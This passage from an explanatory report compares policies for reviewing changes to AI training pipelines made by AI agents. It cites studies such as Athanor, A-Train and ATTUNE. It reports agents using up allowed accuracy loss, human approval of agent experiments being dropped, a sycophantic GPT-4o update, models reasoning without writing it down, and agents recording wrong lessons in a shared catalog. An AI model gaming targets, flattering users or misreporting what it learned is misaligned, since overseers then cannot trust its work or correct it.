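A search for speed also tends to use up whatever loss of quality the target permits, so anyone who sets a tolerance should expect to lose that much. In one task, Ning and colleagues had their agents train an image classifier as quickly as possible while keeping its average accuracy at 96 percent or more. Of 97 attempts, 81 missed that requirement, and the fastest one that met it had an accuracy of 96.008 percent.

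### Automatic adoption of proved changes

A team could automatically adopt any change with a computer-checked proof that it preserves behavior, and let people decide on the rest. The main argument is that a proof covers inputs no tester would try, so it protects behavior nobody has thought to measure. Having a person reread the code adds little to that protection. Automatic adoption also gives people more time to review changes that have no proof.

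A proof is useful only to the extent that it matches the real run. Before a team adopts a kernel, software would have to confirm that the proof covers the matrix sizes, the GPU type and the exact code, and that no operation has become less precise. This seems manageable because a computer can do most of it, but the wait can be a problem. TrainVerify needed 47 hours for its largest plan, so a team that wants to try many layouts may still have people review most of them.

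The policy needs to specify what evidence people must see before they approve a behavior-altering change, because human review doesn't guarantee a good decision. People approved the GPT-4o update, and both expert judgment and forecasts from small training runs can be wrong.

### Judging every change by its results

Another policy is to ignore the two categories and adopt any change that produces a better model, or the same model sooner. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far agents can get this way. Four agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 were given Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and told to turn it into a capable assistant using public data. After 104 hours, at a total cost of about $12,000, they had raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions.

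Zhou and colleagues had also prepared a second set of tests that they kept secret from the agents. The agents' model rose from 9.2 to 48.2 on these tests, so its gain wasn't just an adaptation to the visible ones. The developers' version scored 47.9.

Earlier versions of Athanor required approval for each experiment. Zhou and colleagues dropped this rule because in their experience it held strong agents back more than it helped them. They also note that nobody can evaluate a recipe of this kind without training a model on it. Since every change must meet the same standard, misclassifying one can't do any harm.

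A-Train also supports this policy, because the size of a numerical error was a poor guide to its effect. The agent kept a 4-bit calculation that made large errors in the gradients of individual batches, because those errors barely affected the loss. It rejected a shortcut with a total error of at most 0.25 percent, because the small errors were all in the same direction and made the model worse. A strict tolerance on the calculation would have led to the wrong choice both times.

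This policy depends on good measurements. Athanor's hidden tests use new questions but cover the same kinds of ability as the visible ones, so they wouldn't show, for example, that the model had become more willing to help with a crime. The agents checked the format, length and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Many wrong answers about arithmetic might lower a test score noticeably, but a few dangerous answers about medicine probably wouldn't.

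Measuring everything is also expensive. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, cites research in which verification accounted for 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the cost. Athanor's experience with approvals is with experiments, not adoption. A team can discard the model from a bad experiment, so it can let agents experiment freely and still require approval before a change enters the production pipeline.

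### Reviewing both kinds

A third policy requires a review of every change, including those labeled behavior-preserving, because the label may be wrong. Options such as ATTUNE's expert capacity factor look like speed settings but alter what the model computes. The "systems" agent of Ning and colleagues replaced some of a model's attention layers. A-Train shows that the same code can preserve behavior on one model and alter it on another.

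In that experiment, the agent developed a fast training program on ordinary transformers. The program packed several texts into one row and kept attention from crossing between them. It also checked at startup whether packing changed the model's internal values. The researchers then ran it on Granite-4.0-H, whose Mamba layers carry information along the whole row, so each text influenced the next. The startup check detected the leak and switched packing off. The program then ran at 0.36 times the speed of the standard software, but its loss was as good.

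People can't carefully review hundreds of changes a week, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever looks familiar. Language models can do some of this review, and in A-Train their code review accounted for only about 2 percent of the spending on AI models. But a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same mistakes. The Granite check is more convincing because it compares actual numbers on the model itself, and it takes nobody's time after the first day.

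### Six proposals

The table applies the three policies to six proposed changes.

| Proposed change | Automatic adoption of proved changes | Judging by results | Review of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel with an equivalence proof and a rounding bound | Adopt at once | Adopt if a run is faster and meets the target | Adopt after checking that the proof fits this run |
| Kernel that passed tests but has no proof | Ask a person | Adopt if a run is faster and meets the target | Test awkward sizes and compare gradients first |
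| Sequence packing on a new type of model | Ask a person, unless a proof covers this model | Adopt if a run is faster and meets the target | Check for leaks between texts first |
| 8-bit gradients | Ask a person | Adopt if a full run is faster and meets the target | Also test the model's behavior |
| More program code in the training data | Ask a person | Adopt if scores improve | Also test abilities and behavior unrelated to code |
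| Reward based on users' ratings | Ask a person | Adopt if users prefer the new model | Also run tests that don't depend on ratings, and release gradually |

Automatic adoption is the best policy for the proved kernel. A full training run would add little evidence about equivalence, and ordinary noise might lead the team to reject a correct kernel. The review in the last column can also be automatic, since it only has to compare the proof's conditions with the run's settings. A short trial on the real hardware is still worthwhile, because most proofs assume that the compiler and the chip work correctly.

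Judging a change by its training results is least reliable for the untested cases of the next two proposals. A race in a kernel may corrupt one calculation in a million, and a leak between packed texts may barely change the loss. Direct comparisons with the reference take less compute than a training run and are more likely to reveal either fault.

A change to 8-bit gradients needs measured results, because an equivalence proof in exact arithmetic doesn't cover the coarser rounding. A-Train's results suggest that a team that always refuses lower precision may give up a large speedup. A full training run can settle whether the loss gets worse, but the team would still need to test behavior separately, since two models with the same loss may refuse different requests.

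The last two proposals are meant to change the model, so their review should look for unintended changes. The new reward could cause a problem like the one in the GPT-4o update, which a policy based on results would probably have approved because users seemed to like it. Asking a person to decide didn't prevent that mistake either. An independent test for sycophancy might have, but somebody would have had to think of it in advance. A gradual release limits the harm from problems that nobody anticipated.

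A behavior-preserving change should have a proof that applies to the run or, where none is practical, a direct comparison with the reference on inputs chosen to expose faults. A behavior-altering change should have results from small runs before the team starts a large one. Before the new model replaces the old one, it should pass tests of behavior that the change wasn't supposed to affect, including some tests that the agent or engineer who proposed the change never saw. The team should keep the old version so that it can revert.

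### When nobody knows the category

Many changes fit neither list at first. ATTUNE accepts such a change if it passes the first-step loss check, which avoids rejecting correct speedups. But that check misses many faults, so passing it is weak evidence that an unexamined option preserves behavior.

Suppose an unclassified option cuts the cost of a training run by 1 percent, but the team has to repeat the run if the option turns out to be harmful. The option is worth using only if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 100. If the fault might reach users unnoticed, the chance has to be even lower.

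A harmful option wastes little during a search, because the runs can be short. ATTUNE's benchmark runs on public recipes lasted as few as 14 steps. It therefore makes sense to allow unclassified changes in experiments but block them from production until someone has classified them. Each option needs to be classified only once per software version and model type.

Fan and colleagues apply the stricter rule to OpenRecipes, their public leaderboard of fast training recipes. An entry may contain only changes listed as valid in their registry, and it must pass a comparison of loss curves. A person reviews the evidence before listing the entry. The leaderboard already has more than 60 recipes for more than 20 models, which suggests that the rule leaves plenty of room to make training faster.

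### Spending a speedup

A change correctly classified as behavior-preserving can still do harm, because it keeps the old pipeline's faults and makes training with them faster. How the team uses the time it saves has a larger effect.

ATTUNE made Amazon's training jobs 1.7 times as fast on average. At that speed, a job that used to process 100 billion tokens in ten days would finish in just under six and produce the same model, apart from rounding. The team could also keep training for the full ten days and process 170 billion tokens. This would produce a different model even though every step still computes the same function, so a proof that the steps are equivalent doesn't apply to the decision to train for more of them.

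In one of the Amazon team's largest gains, the new recipe for a 397-billion-parameter model processes 3.9 times as many tokens per GPU but uses half as many GPUs, so the whole job runs about twice as fast.

Ning and colleagues recorded a case in which agents used the time saved by a speedup to train a small language model further. The model started with a score of 0.1618 on CORE, a combined measure of several abilities. A change to its attention layers made training faster and also raised the score to 0.1695. Using the saved time to train on more tokens raised it to 0.2029, and further changes to the amount of data and the schedule raised it to 0.2241. About seven-eighths of the total improvement came after the speedup.

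More training may bring unintended changes too. For example, OpenAI's researchers found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. A team that uses a speedup to train on more tokens should therefore test the new model as it would after any other behavior-altering change.

A team can also use the saved time to run more experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, making all research runs 1.7 times as fast has the same effect as 1.7 times the compute, which multiplies progress by 1.7^0.45, or about 1.27. Proved kernels would then help the team discover behavior-altering changes about 27 percent faster, and it would have to evaluate correspondingly more of them. The exact figure depends on a very simple model, but the increase is hard to dispute. If reviewers are already the bottleneck, a faster pipeline adds to their backlog.

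### Current practice

AI companies publish much more about how much code AI writes than about what evidence a change to the training pipeline needs before adoption. Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 are among the most detailed. As of September, AI made 91.3 percent of the company's code changes. But according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), people had to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite parts of the work in 88.1 percent of the requests to merge code. The other 11.9 percent needed fewer than three rounds of human instructions.

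The 88 percent measures how much people contribute, not how carefully they check. A person may give an agent ten instructions about the color of a button, or none about a change to the loss function. The figure also doesn't separate behavior-preserving changes from behavior-altering ones. AI could still be contributing a lot. In November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

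Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic stated in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. On these figures, OpenAI's agents are more ready to monitor training than to rewrite that software without supervision.

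Amazon has documented an adoption test in which each of ATTUNE's production recipes replaced an expert-tuned recipe after matching its loss over 100 training steps. Combined with the registry, this match in loss is reasonable evidence for adopting a change of layout or kernel, but far too little for adopting a new data mixture or reward.

ATTUNE's agents had recorded lessons from past tuning in a shared catalog. When Amazon's engineers compared the catalog with the original records, they found that about a fifth of the lessons were wrong. One wrong entry kept a later search from finding the fastest layout. A person now reviews each new lesson before it enters the catalog.
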